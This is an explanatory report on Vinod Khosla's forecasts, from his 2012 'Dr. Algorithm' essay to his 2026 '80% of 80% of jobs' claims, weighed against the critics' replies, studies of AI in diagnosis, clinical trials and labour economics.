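# Vinod Khosla's predictions that AI will replace doctors and most jobs

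## Khosla and his 2012 essay on doctors and algorithms

Vinod Khosla is an Indian-born American technology investor who has predicted since 2012 that software will do most of what doctors do, and since 2014 that it may do the same for most other jobs. He came to the United States in 1976 and earned a master's degree in biomedical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University and an MBA at Stanford. In 1982 he co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems and was its first chief executive. He then spent 18 years at Kleiner Perkins, a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies and relies for its profits on the few that grow very large. His investment in the network equipment maker Juniper Networks earned the firm 2,500 times its money, according to the Fortune profile *Vinod Khosla*.

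In 2004 he started his own firm, Khosla Ventures, which has backed about 450 companies, according to MIT CSAIL's *Khosla Ventures*. The best known is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Khosla invested $50 million in 2019, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no clear way of making money. Lazarus (2026), in *OpenAI's original VC bet*, reports that this was twice as large as any first investment Khosla had made in 40 years, and that he sent his own investors a letter admitting how foolhardy it looked. The money bought 5% of OpenAI at an agreed valuation of $1 billion. According to Lazarus, the stake is now worth billions of dollars.

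His health investments date back to the time of his first forecasts. In June 2012 his firm led a $10.5 million investment in AliveCor, which makes a phone attachment that records the heart's electrical activity, and it put $1 million into CellScope, whose attachment photographs the inside of the ear. He also owned part of Jawbone, which sold a wristband that tracks sleep and steps. The firm's current investments, listed on the Khosla Ventures page *Digital health*, include an AI-assisted primary care service, an AI therapist, an AI copilot for physicians and a tool for radiologists.

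Khosla gains if people believe him. Founders bring him business plans (he has asked for them from the stage), and his companies sell to the patients and hospitals he is trying to persuade. A critic in HealthWorks Collective's *Vinod Khosla and healthcare hi tech bait and switch* read the 2012 essay as a venture capitalist hyping his portfolio. His financial interest is a good reason to check his examples, several of which are companies he part-owns (he generally discloses this), but neither that interest nor the size of his bets shows whether his forecasts are right. Khosla wrote in 2012 that perhaps 90% of the innovators trying to change medicine would fail, and that the few successes would still earn more than the others lost. An investor with such returns can do very well from ideas that are each more likely to be wrong than right.

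In a 2017 Xconomy interview, *Vinod Khosla on A.I., Health, and the Future of Working (or Not)*, Khosla said that he calls everything he writes "speculation, not prediction". But the 2012 essay includes dates and phrases like "more likely than not", and it seems fair to hold him to those.

### Being able to do the work, and taking the job

Khosla mixes two different forecasts in almost everything he has said about work. The first is a capability claim, that AI will be able to do a piece of work, whether or not anyone allows or pays for its use. The second is that AI will cause displacement, meaning that people lose paid work because machines do it instead.

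If a program reads heart tracings more accurately than cardiologists do, a claim about AI's capability at that task has come true, even if no hospital ever buys the program. The program displaces cardiologists only if a regulator approves it, insurers pay for it, patients tolerate it, and hospitals then cut cardiologists' hours instead of having each one see more patients. Khosla once cited the autopilot, which does most commercial flying, as proof that automation had already reached skilled work, but airlines still employ pilots in the cockpit.

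Khosla often talks about what AI will be able to do rather than whether it will actually replace workers, though he doesn't always keep to this distinction and headlines rarely reflect it. In Fortune's *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), he spoke of jobs "capable of being done by an AI" and expected an interim period in which every professional trains four AI "interns". He also thought German companies, with labor representatives on their boards, were very unlikely to let AI replace jobs.

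### The argument of the essay

A skiing accident prompted Khosla to write the essay. He tore a knee ligament the day before Christmas, took the scan to three doctors and got three different recommendations, as he later told Xconomy. He had also been looking at nonprofit health work in India and concluded that the country could not train enough doctors even with an unlimited budget. He wrote the essay in bed, and the technology news site TechCrunch published it in January 2012. *Do we Need Doctors or Algorithms?* uses the name "Dr. Algorithm", or Dr. A, for software that diagnoses patients and advises on treatment.

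Khosla starts with an ordinary visit. The patient travels, waits, sees a nurse who checks the vital signs, and describes the symptoms to a doctor. The doctor looks in the throat or listens to the lungs, names a diagnosis and writes a prescription, all in 15 minutes or less. Most of the time, Khosla says, the result is a routine diagnosis with a standard treatment. On this account, a visit consists of collecting data, much of which the patient supplies by talking, and matching it to a known condition. A phone could do much of the collecting and a program could do the matching. Khosla asks whether every diagnostician really needs ten or more years of education if a doctor gets the answer right 90% of the time from such superficial inputs. He gives no source for the 90% figure, though much of his argument depends on it.

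Khosla also argues that computers can store more medical information than doctors can remember. No doctor can recall all of medical school twenty years later, the whole of the *Physicians' Desk Reference* (a thick drug manual), or a patient's blood glucose from two years ago. A computer can hold all of it, along with the latest research. Khosla gives the example of his own "very good doctor", who did not check for his genetic insensitivity to metformin, a diabetes drug.

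Software could also draw on data that doctors never had. Khosla lists phone apps that measure heart rate or judge the cancer risk of a skin lesion from a photograph, wristbands that would soon record breathing and stress, genetic tests, and measurements of the proteins in a drop of blood. Much of this data would come from healthy people, giving the software a baseline for each person that most doctors lack. He expected these everyday readings to greatly outnumber the tests that doctors order when someone is already sick. He also thought machine translation techniques could turn people's vague descriptions of symptoms ("buzzy", "less energy in the morning") into medical terms.

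Khosla's argument doesn't require a program as good as a great doctor, because he compares Dr. A with the median one. He points out that 80% of doctors are, by definition, below the top 20%. This standard is much easier to meet, but it is reasonable, since most patients get an average doctor, and in parts of India they get none. Khosla was writing a year after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and he judged 90% of medical diagnosis to be easier than winning the quiz.

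### The timetable and its conditions

Khosla gave his forecasts as intervals from early 2012. In calendar years they come out as follows.

| Forecast | Khosla's interval | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| Software offers second opinions | three to seven years | 2015 to 2019 |
| "Bionic software" amplifies doctors' understanding | five to ten years, given enough patient data | 2017 to 2022 |
| A phone assistant gives an opinion far more accurate than the average physician's | 10 to 15 years | 2022 to 2027 |
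| Software still needs the top 10 to 20% of doctors to help it improve | at least two decades | to 2032 or later |

The first two intervals have question marks in the original. The third is the firmest and the easiest to test, because Khosla specified the standard as the opinion he could get "today", in 2012, from an average physician. The essay's dates apply only to what the technology will be able to do. Khosla gave no date for his boldest prediction, that "eventually" people won't need the average doctor and will have better and cheaper care for 90 to 99% of their medical needs.

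His third forecast depended on investment and innovation continuing, and on the American Medical Association, the main national body of US doctors, being kept from quashing the effort politically. The second condition would better suit a forecast about displacement, because a doctors' lobby can keep software out of clinics but has much less power to stop anyone from building it.

In the essay, Khosla keeps several roles for human doctors. Like the television diagnostician Gregory House, the best would work on puzzles beyond the software, and they would also help improve it. Surgeons would stay "for a little while". The rest would have more time to offer empathy, advice and a better bedside manner. But in a December 2012 article for Fortune, *Technology Will Replace 80-Percent of What Doctors Do*, he argued that comforting patients and answering their questions generally doesn't require a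 medical degree, and that nurses and social workers could do it as well or better for less money. He told MIT Technology Review, in *More Phones, Fewer Doctors* (2014), that medical schools select for IQ and hard work, and asked why care should not come from "the most humane humans". He still wanted doctors in the burn unit. Giving the comforting role to others is a large change for doctors' jobs, because empathy is what keeps the average doctor employed in the January essay.

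### Eighty percent of doctors, or of what doctors do

On August 28, 2012, Khosla spoke in San Francisco at the Health Innovation Summit, a conference run by Rock Health, which funds young health companies. Davis Liu, a family physician who was in the audience, reports in *Vinod Khosla* that Khosla said health care is "like witchcraft", that building a driverless car is a hundred times more complex than making a correct diagnosis, and that machines could replace 80% of doctors. Khosla challenged any doctor in the room to disagree, and nobody spoke.

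Liu wondered where the 80% came from. It may have come from Khosla's remark, recorded in Liu's own notes, that the machine would need the expertise of a doctor at the 80th percentile. A program at that level would be better at diagnosis than 80% of doctors, but it wouldn't necessarily be able to replace any of them, because doctors also do other work, such as setting broken arms.

Other versions soon appeared. MedCity News reported the same speech as a forecast about 80% of "a doctor's expertise". In the December article Khosla himself wrote that computers would replace 80% of what doctors do. The following year he complained that reporters, "English majors" as he called them, had misunderstood him. He stood by the remark, according to VentureBeat's *Khosla explains his robots replacing doctors comment*, and restated it as 80% of doctors' functions by 2025, adding that this was a statement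 of probability. A narrower version, which covers only diagnostic and prescription work, turns up in a book excerpt by the physician Robert Wachter, KQED's *Will Computers Ever Be Able to Make Diagnoses as Well as Physicians?*

The share of doctors who lose their jobs can differ widely from the share of tasks that machines take over. Suppose 100 doctors each spend 80% of their hours on work that machines could do. If the number of patients stays the same and the remaining tasks can be freely reassigned among doctors, 20 doctors can handle them and 80 lose their jobs. If cheaper care doubles the number of patients, there is work for 40 doctors, and if it brings in five times as many, there is work for all 100. Khosla predicted in the December article that physicians would handle many more patients, and also that "we'll need fewer doctors". He gave no figures for either, so the article doesn't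 show how many fewer doctors he expected.

Eric Topol, a cardiologist and leading advocate of digital medicine, replied that he and Khosla were "completely aligned" on the need to transform medicine through technology, but he did not accept that this would replace 80% of the physician workforce. The conference's hosts quoted his reply in *Vinod Khosla on Health Innovation* at Rock Health.

### What the first critics said

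Liu called Khosla's criticism of the health care system "completely valid", but he doubted that software could absorb all of a doctor's experience, intuition and listening, or that outsiders could fix medicine without working with doctors. Khosla's December article answers both points without naming Liu. His reply on listening was the one about nurses and social workers, which addresses comfort but not intuition, which is part of making the diagnosis. On outsiders, he argued that drug companies, device makers and the medical establishment profit from things as they are and will seldom disrupt themselves, although entrepreneurs should draw on the many insiders who understand medicine.

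A physician rebutted the witchcraft remark more directly in *Should Computers Replace Physicians?* in The New Atlantis, answering that doctors use evidence from studies where it exists, and otherwise reason from what biologists know about the body and about drugs. To support the charge, Khosla had cited a trial in which researchers gave 82 intensive care patients fever-reducing drugs either at 101.3°F, the usual practice, or only at 104°F. Seven died in the first group and one in the second, and the researchers stopped the trial. But the trial was small and covered only the very sick, and medical researchers were themselves testing the old habit. His other example is better. Researchers asked 40 cardiologists whether the same patient should have heart surgery, and half said yes. Two years later, given the same data, 40% had changed their minds. Their judgments were inconsistent, but "witchcraft"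 is still the wrong word for that. By 2017 Khosla was describing the practice of medicine to Xconomy as "pretty damn good".

The same physician thought Khosla had described the wrong kind of visit. Fifteen minutes is enough for strep throat or a couple of stitches, but not to get a diabetic patient to take her medication, or to persuade a mother that her child may not have attention deficit disorder and should wait before starting Ritalin. The New Atlantis piece describes such visits as slow negotiations that depend on trust, which the physician thought no computer could earn. The physician also conceded that doctors forget, that they fall behind the research, and that in one study 15% of patients diagnosed with Parkinson's disease did not clearly meet the criteria for it. Khosla seems never to have answered this critic directly. His general reply, that the human side of care needs no medical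 degree, has some force here, since a good nurse can also negotiate with a diabetic patient, but it would move the work to someone else on the staff rather than to a machine.

Wachter, who works at the University of California, San Francisco, put his objections to Khosla in person on April 29, 2014. Unlike a quiz question, which has one right answer, a diagnosis is often a matter of probability and may become clear only over weeks, he wrote. A frightened patient and a calm one can report the same chest pain in the same words, and the tone matters. His best point is about collecting facts, which the 2012 essay treats as the easy part. A tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, is rare and often fatal. A doctor who suspects one asks whether the pain bores through to the back and compares the blood pressure in the two arms. If the doctor doesn't suspect a tear, these facts never reach the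 record, and no algorithm can use them. The essay had dismissed this problem by saying that patients supply the symptoms anyway. By December 2012, Khosla himself was writing that patients are bad at communicating what is going on, and he expected better dialogue software to draw it out of them.

Wachter also raised the "eyeball test", an experienced doctor's ability to see that one of two patients is sick even when both have the same temperature, heart rate and blood counts. He suggested that Khosla surely judged company founders the same way. Khosla asked whether the doctor's clue was "not measurable" or just not being measured, and predicted that a rigorous study would find the eyeball test far less effective than doctors think. This is a fair answer, but neither of them had such a study to cite.

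Researchers in the 1970s had also promised programs that would match or replace diagnosticians, but by the mid-1980s the programs had failed on real patients and hardly anyone used them. In KQED's excerpt, Khosla anticipated this objection. He called the medical AI of the day "Version 0" and told people to expect jokes about it. He compared it with the enormous cellphones of the late 1980s, but nobody could test that reply on the software of 2014.

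## The medical forecast revised and tested, 2014 to 2026

Khosla soon put dates on the versions of Dr. Algorithm in his slides *2030*, from version 0 in 2015 to version 7 in 2029, with two to three years per generation. On that schedule, the software of December 2026 falls between versions 5 and 6. On another slide he wrote, "I will be wrong on the specifics but directionally right".

Khosla made his full argument under the title "20-percent doctor included", first in an article that the blog post *20 doctors included* quoted on May 20, 2014. A paper of about 110 pages followed in September 2016, according to Xconomy.

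In Khosla Ventures' summary of *"20 Percent Doctor Included" & Dr. Algorithm*, Khosla clarified that the 80% refers to physicians' work, not to the share of physicians replaced. He expected machines to take over most diagnosis, prescribing and monitoring, which might in time approach 80% of the hours that internists (doctors who treat adults without operating) spend on medicine. He expected internal medicine to change most. Surgery and other procedures would take longer, partly because of the manual skill involved and partly because doctors have an incentive to do more of them.

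Khosla also pushed back the date. In 2013 he had spoken of software replacing 80% of doctors' functions by 2025. In the 2016 paper, software would mostly assist doctors for the next decade and replace the 80% "over a few decades", which means roughly the 2040s. Technology would amplify the remaining 20%. An average physician or nurse would perform like the best specialists, and one primary care doctor might do the work of six specialists for a patient with several diseases. Khosla presented this as better coordination, but it would also take patients away from the specialists.

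The paper leaves empathy and ethical choices to doctors. That doesn't fit easily with Khosla's view that care should come from "the most humane humans", since he thinks medical schools don't select for compassion. His slides qualify this a little by adding that doctors can be humane too. In a 2019 conversation with former Cleveland Clinic head Toby Cosgrove, published by Khosla Ventures, he again assigned "the human element of care" to people and complex diagnosis to machines, since no physician can make sense of 5,000 protein measurements. But the slides also cite a 2010 study in which most hospital patients preferred to get their discharge instructions from a computer character rather than a doctor or nurse. If that preference holds generally, machines could take over some of the human element too.

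### Doctors who disagree

Khosla's main evidence against doctors is that they disagree with each other and with themselves. His slides list 58 experts' estimates of the chance that a procedure will have a particular outcome, which range from 0% to 100%. When Cleveland Clinic doctors reviewed other doctors' work, they disagreed with the initial diagnosis in 11% of cases and recommended major changes to the treatment in 18%.

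The example of the 40 cardiologists, which Khosla gave MIT Technology Review in 2014, seems to be wrong in its details. In his own slides the doctors are surgeons, the heart isn't mentioned, and the source is a 1990 JAMA article by David Eddy, a physician and health economist. The blog post *Scientific Medicine* (2011) quotes an account of Eddy's version, in which half of a group of surgeons would recommend surgery after reading about a case, and two years later "as many as 40 percent" would change their answers. It looks as if a percentage became a number of doctors, surgeons became cardiologists, and an upper limit became the result. Eddy was summarizing research, probably including a survey of surgeons by Rutkow and colleagues, which *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* cites on the same question.

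The underlying point still holds after the correction. In a later study, described in HealthExec's *Surgeons' perceptions of risk of operations vary widely*, more than 750 surgeons read four cases, and in three of them they split almost evenly on whether to operate. But surgeons are most likely to split when operating and waiting have similar prospects, so surveys like this don't measure how often doctors disagree about ordinary patients.

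Khosla concludes too much from the disagreement. It is good evidence that the average doctor is easy to outperform, but a program that always gives the same answer can still be wrong. And not every patient has one right answer, as he said of his own knee. Two people with the same torn ligament and the same odds could sensibly choose different treatments if one of them skis for a living.

### Watson and its successors

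Khosla had judged most diagnosis to be easier than winning *Jeopardy!*, but IBM's Watson, whose win on the show had encouraged him in 2012, did badly in medicine. IBM sold Watson to hospitals as a tool for advising on cancer treatment. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston shelved its Watson project after spending about $62 million, and in 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health data business to an investment firm.

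Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have done much better. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a step-by-step test. The doctor or program starts with little information, chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, pays a notional price for the tests, and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. Physicians with a median of 12 years' experience got 20% of the cases right, at an average cost of $2,963 per case. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that Microsoft's "diagnostic orchestrator", a system built on existing language models, got up to 85% right.

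That comparison makes the software look better than it should. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that it included only 21 physicians, all generalists, who had to work without textbooks or colleagues. A generalist would normally consult someone about a case this unusual. Still, Khosla's 2012 essay left such cases to doctors like Gregory House, and he seems to have underestimated the software there.

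Fairer tests have produced smaller gaps between AI and doctors. A table published with *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, includes a study by Brodeur and colleagues of 76 real emergency room cases. Two doctors graded the diagnoses without knowing whether a physician or OpenAI's o1 model had made them. At triage, when doctors know the least about a patient, the model was right or nearly right in 67.1% of cases and the physicians in 55.3%. The model worked only from text and couldn't see scans or the patient. In another study in the table, actors played patients in 159 typed consultations. A Google model's first diagnosis was correct 78% of the time, compared with 66% for 20 primary care doctors, who weren't used to working by text chat.

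Khosla's firmest forecast was that an assistant "far more accurate" than the average physician of 2012 would arrive between 2022 and 2027. Within that period, software became more accurate than the average physician on written and typed cases. The phrase "far more accurate" fits its results on journal puzzles better than its results on emergency room cases.

A doctor's job also involves more than diagnosis. *KlinikeBench* (2026), a September test of 31 models on 333 clinical tasks, checks whether a model also asks the necessary questions and takes the required actions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 diagnosed 90.7% of cases correctly but completed only 29.4% of the tasks in full. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 87.4% and 24.3%. GPT-6 Astra asked 88% of the necessary questions, though Wachter had thought software would do this badly, but it completed the required actions in only 39.3% of cases. *PhysicianBench*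 (2026), which sets long tasks in patient records, had a similar result in May. The best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in all three attempts on 28% of the tasks. Older models did far worse on both tests, so newer ones may soon beat these scores.

Khosla's assistant was also meant to work on a patient's phone, but patients may use it badly. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in about a third of cases at most, no better than people using their usual methods. Some of those using the models left out important details, and some overlooked a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at getting the necessary details from people.

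### AI in working clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested whether AI helps real patients. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who train for three years and then serve a supervised internship. AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reads their notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds nothing wrong, yellow for advice the clinician may ignore, and red for a problem the clinician has to look at before continuing.

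*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

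*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, stricter trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The officers with AI wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% of patients whose officers worked without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The tool may therefore help a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

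Most of these patients had fevers or infections, and about 98% avoided treatment failure either way. Khosla told Xconomy in 2017 that with flu "it doesn't matter what advice you get", because you recover just as fast. If he is right, better diagnosis can't do much for a large part of primary care, which is also the part he expected software to take over first.

### Leaving the doctor out

In his 2016 paper, Khosla expected software that assists doctors to be the main product of the following decade. He went further in August 2026 with *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in JAMA with the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler and Neal Khosla. They argue that AI working alone is likely to outperform doctors, with or without AI, at questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and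 managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" kinds of clinical work by 2030.

The Medical Economics essay *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) relies on a review of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. Combining people with AI improved results when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. The essay gives two reasons. People, especially experts, override algorithms even after hearing that the algorithms are more accurate, and doctors who rely on AI may lose their skills.

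Three randomized trials in the Nature Medicine table allow a rough check, because each includes doctors alone, doctors with AI, and AI alone.

| Task and number of doctors | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six written cases, 50 doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top ten, 302 journal cases, 20 doctors | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Managing treatment, five written cases, 92 doctors | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

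In every trial, doctors did better with AI than without it, but they never did better than the AI alone. The gap between doctors using AI and the AI alone ranges from less than one point to 16, and seems to depend heavily on the task.

Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, replied in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better on measurable steps doesn't necessarily mean better care. He cited the Kenyan trial, in which the notes improved but the patients' results did not. This is a strong objection, and the essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations.

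Yet the same trial also contains some of the best evidence for Khosla's side. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated about 92% of the AI's advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. The clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 71.6%. They often ignored good advice, much as the essay predicts. The panel also found 42 pieces of advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, which nobody would have caught without a clinician.

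Khosla also has a financial interest in this argument. He has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI care company run by his son, Neal Khosla.

### Why doctors still have their jobs

AI has barely begun to replace doctors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2025 that jobs for physicians and surgeons would grow by about 3% between 2024 and 2034. Radiology has more approved AI products than any other specialty, but US training programs in diagnostic radiology offered a record number of places in 2025. In November 2026, *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) still described the replacement of doctors as a future possibility, though investors are taking it seriously. Oura, which makes a ring that tracks the wearer's heart rate and breathing, had just announced plans to buy Counsel Health, an AI-based primary care company.

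Much of the delay comes from rules that assume a doctor is present. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, there is no payment category for care delivered without a clinician, and regulation and liability law assume that a human is supervising. A hospital that removes the doctor may lose its payment for the visit and take on an undefined legal risk. These rules also make evidence harder to gather, because researchers can't easily test AI alone on real patients while the law expects a doctor to be in charge.

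In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions without a doctor signing each one. A clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, so the software takes over one of the simplest parts of a doctor's job.

The profession wants to keep the rules. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. In 2012 Khosla had said his forecast would hold only if the association didn't block the technology. The association hasn't stopped anyone from building the software, but its position protects doctors' jobs if lawmakers and insurers follow it.

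Other causes would remain even if the rules changed. Robots can't yet deliver babies or perform surgery and colonoscopies by themselves. AI that assists doctors doesn't necessarily save labor either, and in the Kenyan trial the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without it. Many people also need more care than they get. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, against 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. Battelle (2025), in *Will AI Replace Doctors?*, reports Khosla's prediction that AI would let doctors extend their care five to ten times over. Patients in poor countries could use that much more care. It is much less clear that Americans could, and if they couldn't, the United States would need fewer doctors.

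### A free AI doctor

Khosla proposed skipping most of these steps on March 24, 2026, at the Hill & Valley Forum, a Washington conference for policymakers and technology companies. *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish* (Munis, 2026) quotes him as saying the United States "could develop a free doctor and offer it to everybody on the planet". He called the project "doable in the next two, three years", which means by March 2029 at the latest, and said this doctor would have more expertise than any human doctor.

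The software itself would be cheap. In the Kenyan trial, the language model cost about four cents per patient, but Penda still had to pay for clinicians, laboratory tests and drugs. Even if an AI doctor were free, someone would have to pay for the blood tests it recommended. If people used the software alone at home, it would also have to overcome the problem that Bean and colleagues found.

Khosla sees politics as the main obstacle, and he pointed to a bill in the New York legislature that would ban AI from giving medical or legal advice. Senator Maria Cantwell, who was on the same panel, made the more modest suggestion of giving the public tools that use sophisticated health information, with privacy protections. Such tools could inform people without prescribing anything. Allowing an AI doctor to prescribe would be much harder, because each state decides who may practice medicine there,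 and the federal government would have to persuade the states or override them by law.

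## From doctors to most jobs, 2014 to 2026

In a 2014 Forbes essay, "The Next Technology Revolution Will Drive Abundance and Income Disparity", Khosla extended his forecast from doctors to most other workers. The same text appears in Khosla Ventures' *The Case for Intelligent Failure to Invent the Future*. He listed workers whose judgment his portfolio companies were trying to replace with machine learning, including farm workers, hamburger cooks, legal researchers and psychiatrists.

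Khosla argues that earlier machines made each worker more productive, so employers still wanted workers and could pay them more. When the machines changed, people went back to school and learned to use the new ones. He thinks neither pattern will continue once software has better judgment than the people it used to help. A trained analyst can add little to a program that makes better decisions, and retraining won't help if the program improves faster than people can study. He expected the top 10 to 20% of any profession to keep doing well, but most of the others to face less demand and lower pay, even while the economy grew.

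The history is only partly right, because engines often replaced human muscle instead of amplifying it. Khosla himself writes that people lost "the physical labor battle" to them. Displaced workers found other jobs largely because engines couldn't think. This helps his case, since software with human judgment would compete for the jobs those workers moved into.

Khosla's point about education is also sound if software outpaces the typical worker, but he mostly assumes that it will. He first describes what is possible, "without speculating on what is probable", and later calls it likely that software will outpace people in many or most fields. He gives impressive examples, including driverless cars, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm and a program that schedules night work on the Hong Kong subway, but they fall far short of covering most jobs.

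He also cites a finding that 47% of 702 kinds of job are at risk of automation, and considers it an underestimate. The figure comes from the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who estimated that 47% of US jobs, not 47% of occupations, were at high risk. They were estimating which jobs could be automated, and did not try to predict how many would disappear.

### Will new jobs replace the old ones?

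Economists' standard reply to forecasts like this is that people who fear machines often assume there is a fixed amount of work, a mistake known as the lump-of-labor fallacy. When machines make one thing cheaper, buyers have money left for other things, which someone has to produce. Milton Friedman thought that human wants were infinite, so this process need never end. Keynes seems to have underestimated those wants when he predicted in 1930 that the working week would be 15 hours by 2030, a prediction Royle (2024) recalls in *Silicon Valley billionaire Vinod Khosla says AI will handle 80% of work*.

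Khosla accepts much of this. He suspects Friedman was right about wants, and gives his own examples of new work, such as film producers, professional snowboarders and people who sell crafts on Etsy. But he questions whether people will do the new work. If machines can also meet the new wants better and more cheaply, endless demand doesn't guarantee jobs for people. He adds that economists are extrapolating from a correlation, which can stop holding when its causes change.

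This is a good answer to the claim that new jobs must appear, but it doesn't show that they won't. Someone who is worse than a machine at everything can still be worth hiring while machines are scarce, because a machine that is busy with one task can't do another. Economists call this comparative advantage. It makes it likely that people will still have some work, but not that the work will pay well. Few customers will pay a translator much more than they would pay for an equally good machine translation, which may cost a few cents.

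In 2024, Khosla made a more specific argument in *AI: Dystopia or Utopia?*, a 13,000-word Khosla Ventures essay. If AI makes some kind of expertise 90% cheaper, people must buy ten times as much of it to keep total spending the same. Khosla thinks demand could grow a lot for preventive and mental health care. But no company needs ten times as many audits, and nobody has more than 24 hours a day for entertainment. This improves on the 2014 argument because economists can check it one industry at a time, but it doesn't settle whether the accountants who lose their jobs will find others.

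Khosla is more hopeful on that question than his reputation suggests. In his Financial Times op-ed of June 2026, which also appears as Kritik Bakis' *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates* (2026), he predicts that AI will make it easy for 50 million Americans to work again as "micro-entrepreneurs" by 2035. AI would handle their finances, marketing and legal needs while they practiced a craft, and buyers would pay for the human touch. Fifty million equals nearly a third of the people now employed in the United States. He gives no evidence that buyers want that much handmade work.

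Several Wall Street firms also expect new jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla believes AI will be able to do 80%*, reports that Citadel Securities pointed to an 11% rise in demand for software engineers over a year. Morgan Stanley predicted new roles such as chief AI officer and computational geneticist, and an AI tool at Deutsche Bank's research institute forecast 92 million jobs lost and 170 million created by 2030. Only the rise in demand for software engineers is an observed change. It is evidence against a quick collapse of the profession, but it provides little evidence about what happens once AI can work without the engineers.

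### The 80/80 claim

In the 2024 essay, Khosla estimates that over the next 25 years AI can do "possibly 80% of 80% of all jobs". The sentence Royle quoted in September 2024 has "maybe more" instead of "possibly" and gives no date.

He has often repeated the claim since. *Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla predicts AI will replace 80% of jobs* (Lutz, 2025) quotes him from a podcast with investor Jack Altman, and *AI could replace 80% of work in most jobs* (New India Abroad) quotes him from a podcast with Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath. The March 2026 wording below comes from his interview with Fortune, and the June wording comes from the op-ed.

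| When | Khosla's wording | Date he gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI "possibly" can do 80% of 80% of jobs | over 25 years, so by about 2049 |
| July 2025 | AI "will be able to do" 80% of any valuable job, and 80% of all jobs | within five years, so by mid-2030 |
| August 2025 | "Almost certainly", AI will be able to do most of 80% of jobs | three to five years, so 2028 to 2030 |
| March 2026 | 80% of jobs "will be capable of being done by an AI" | starting in about 2030 |
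| June 2026 | "I'm certain AI will do" 80% of the work in 80% of jobs | "faster than most believe" |

In less than a year Khosla brought the date forward by almost two decades, and by June 2026 he had gone from "possibly" to "certain". AI improved quickly in that period, so some revision was reasonable, but this one is very large for a forecast about the whole economy.

If all jobs involve the same amount of work, 80% of the work in 80% of jobs is 64% of all work (0.8 × 0.8). This assumes AI can do none of the work in the other 20% of jobs. If it could do nearly 80% of that work too, the total would approach 80%.

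In March 2026 Khosla rounded the 64% to "two-thirds of all jobs", but the figure is a share of work, not of jobs. AI might not be able to do any job from start to finish, because a person would still do a fifth of each one. If 100 people each work 40 hours a week, AI could do 32 hours for each of 80 people, or 2,560 of the 4,000 total hours, which would leave 1,440. If employers combined the remaining hours into full-time jobs and produced no more than before, they would need 36 people. If every job includes something that only its holder can do, all 100 people would stay, but 80 of them would have one day's work a week.

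### From "can do" to "will replace"

News reports have often turned this claim about what AI could do into a forecast that it will displace workers. Lutz quoted Khosla on what AI "will be able to do", under the headline that AI "will replace 80% of jobs by 2030". (Fortune used generative AI to write the first draft, which an editor checked.) Munis' March 2026 headline described the jobs as vanishing. The clearest example is OECD's *Vinod Khosla Predicts AI Will Replace 80% of Jobs by 2030* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. Its AI-generated first sentence describes AI only as "capable of performing" those jobs.

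Khosla is partly to blame for headlines that exaggerate his predictions. He told Kamath that "most of the jobs you see today will be automated", according to Business Today's *AI could replace 80% of jobs in 5 years* (2025). In the same conversation he predicted that software services, a large Indian industry, would "mostly disappear", then explained that he meant "transform pretty radically". In his June 2026 op-ed he wrote that AI *will do* the work, and he assumed mass underemployment by the next decade.

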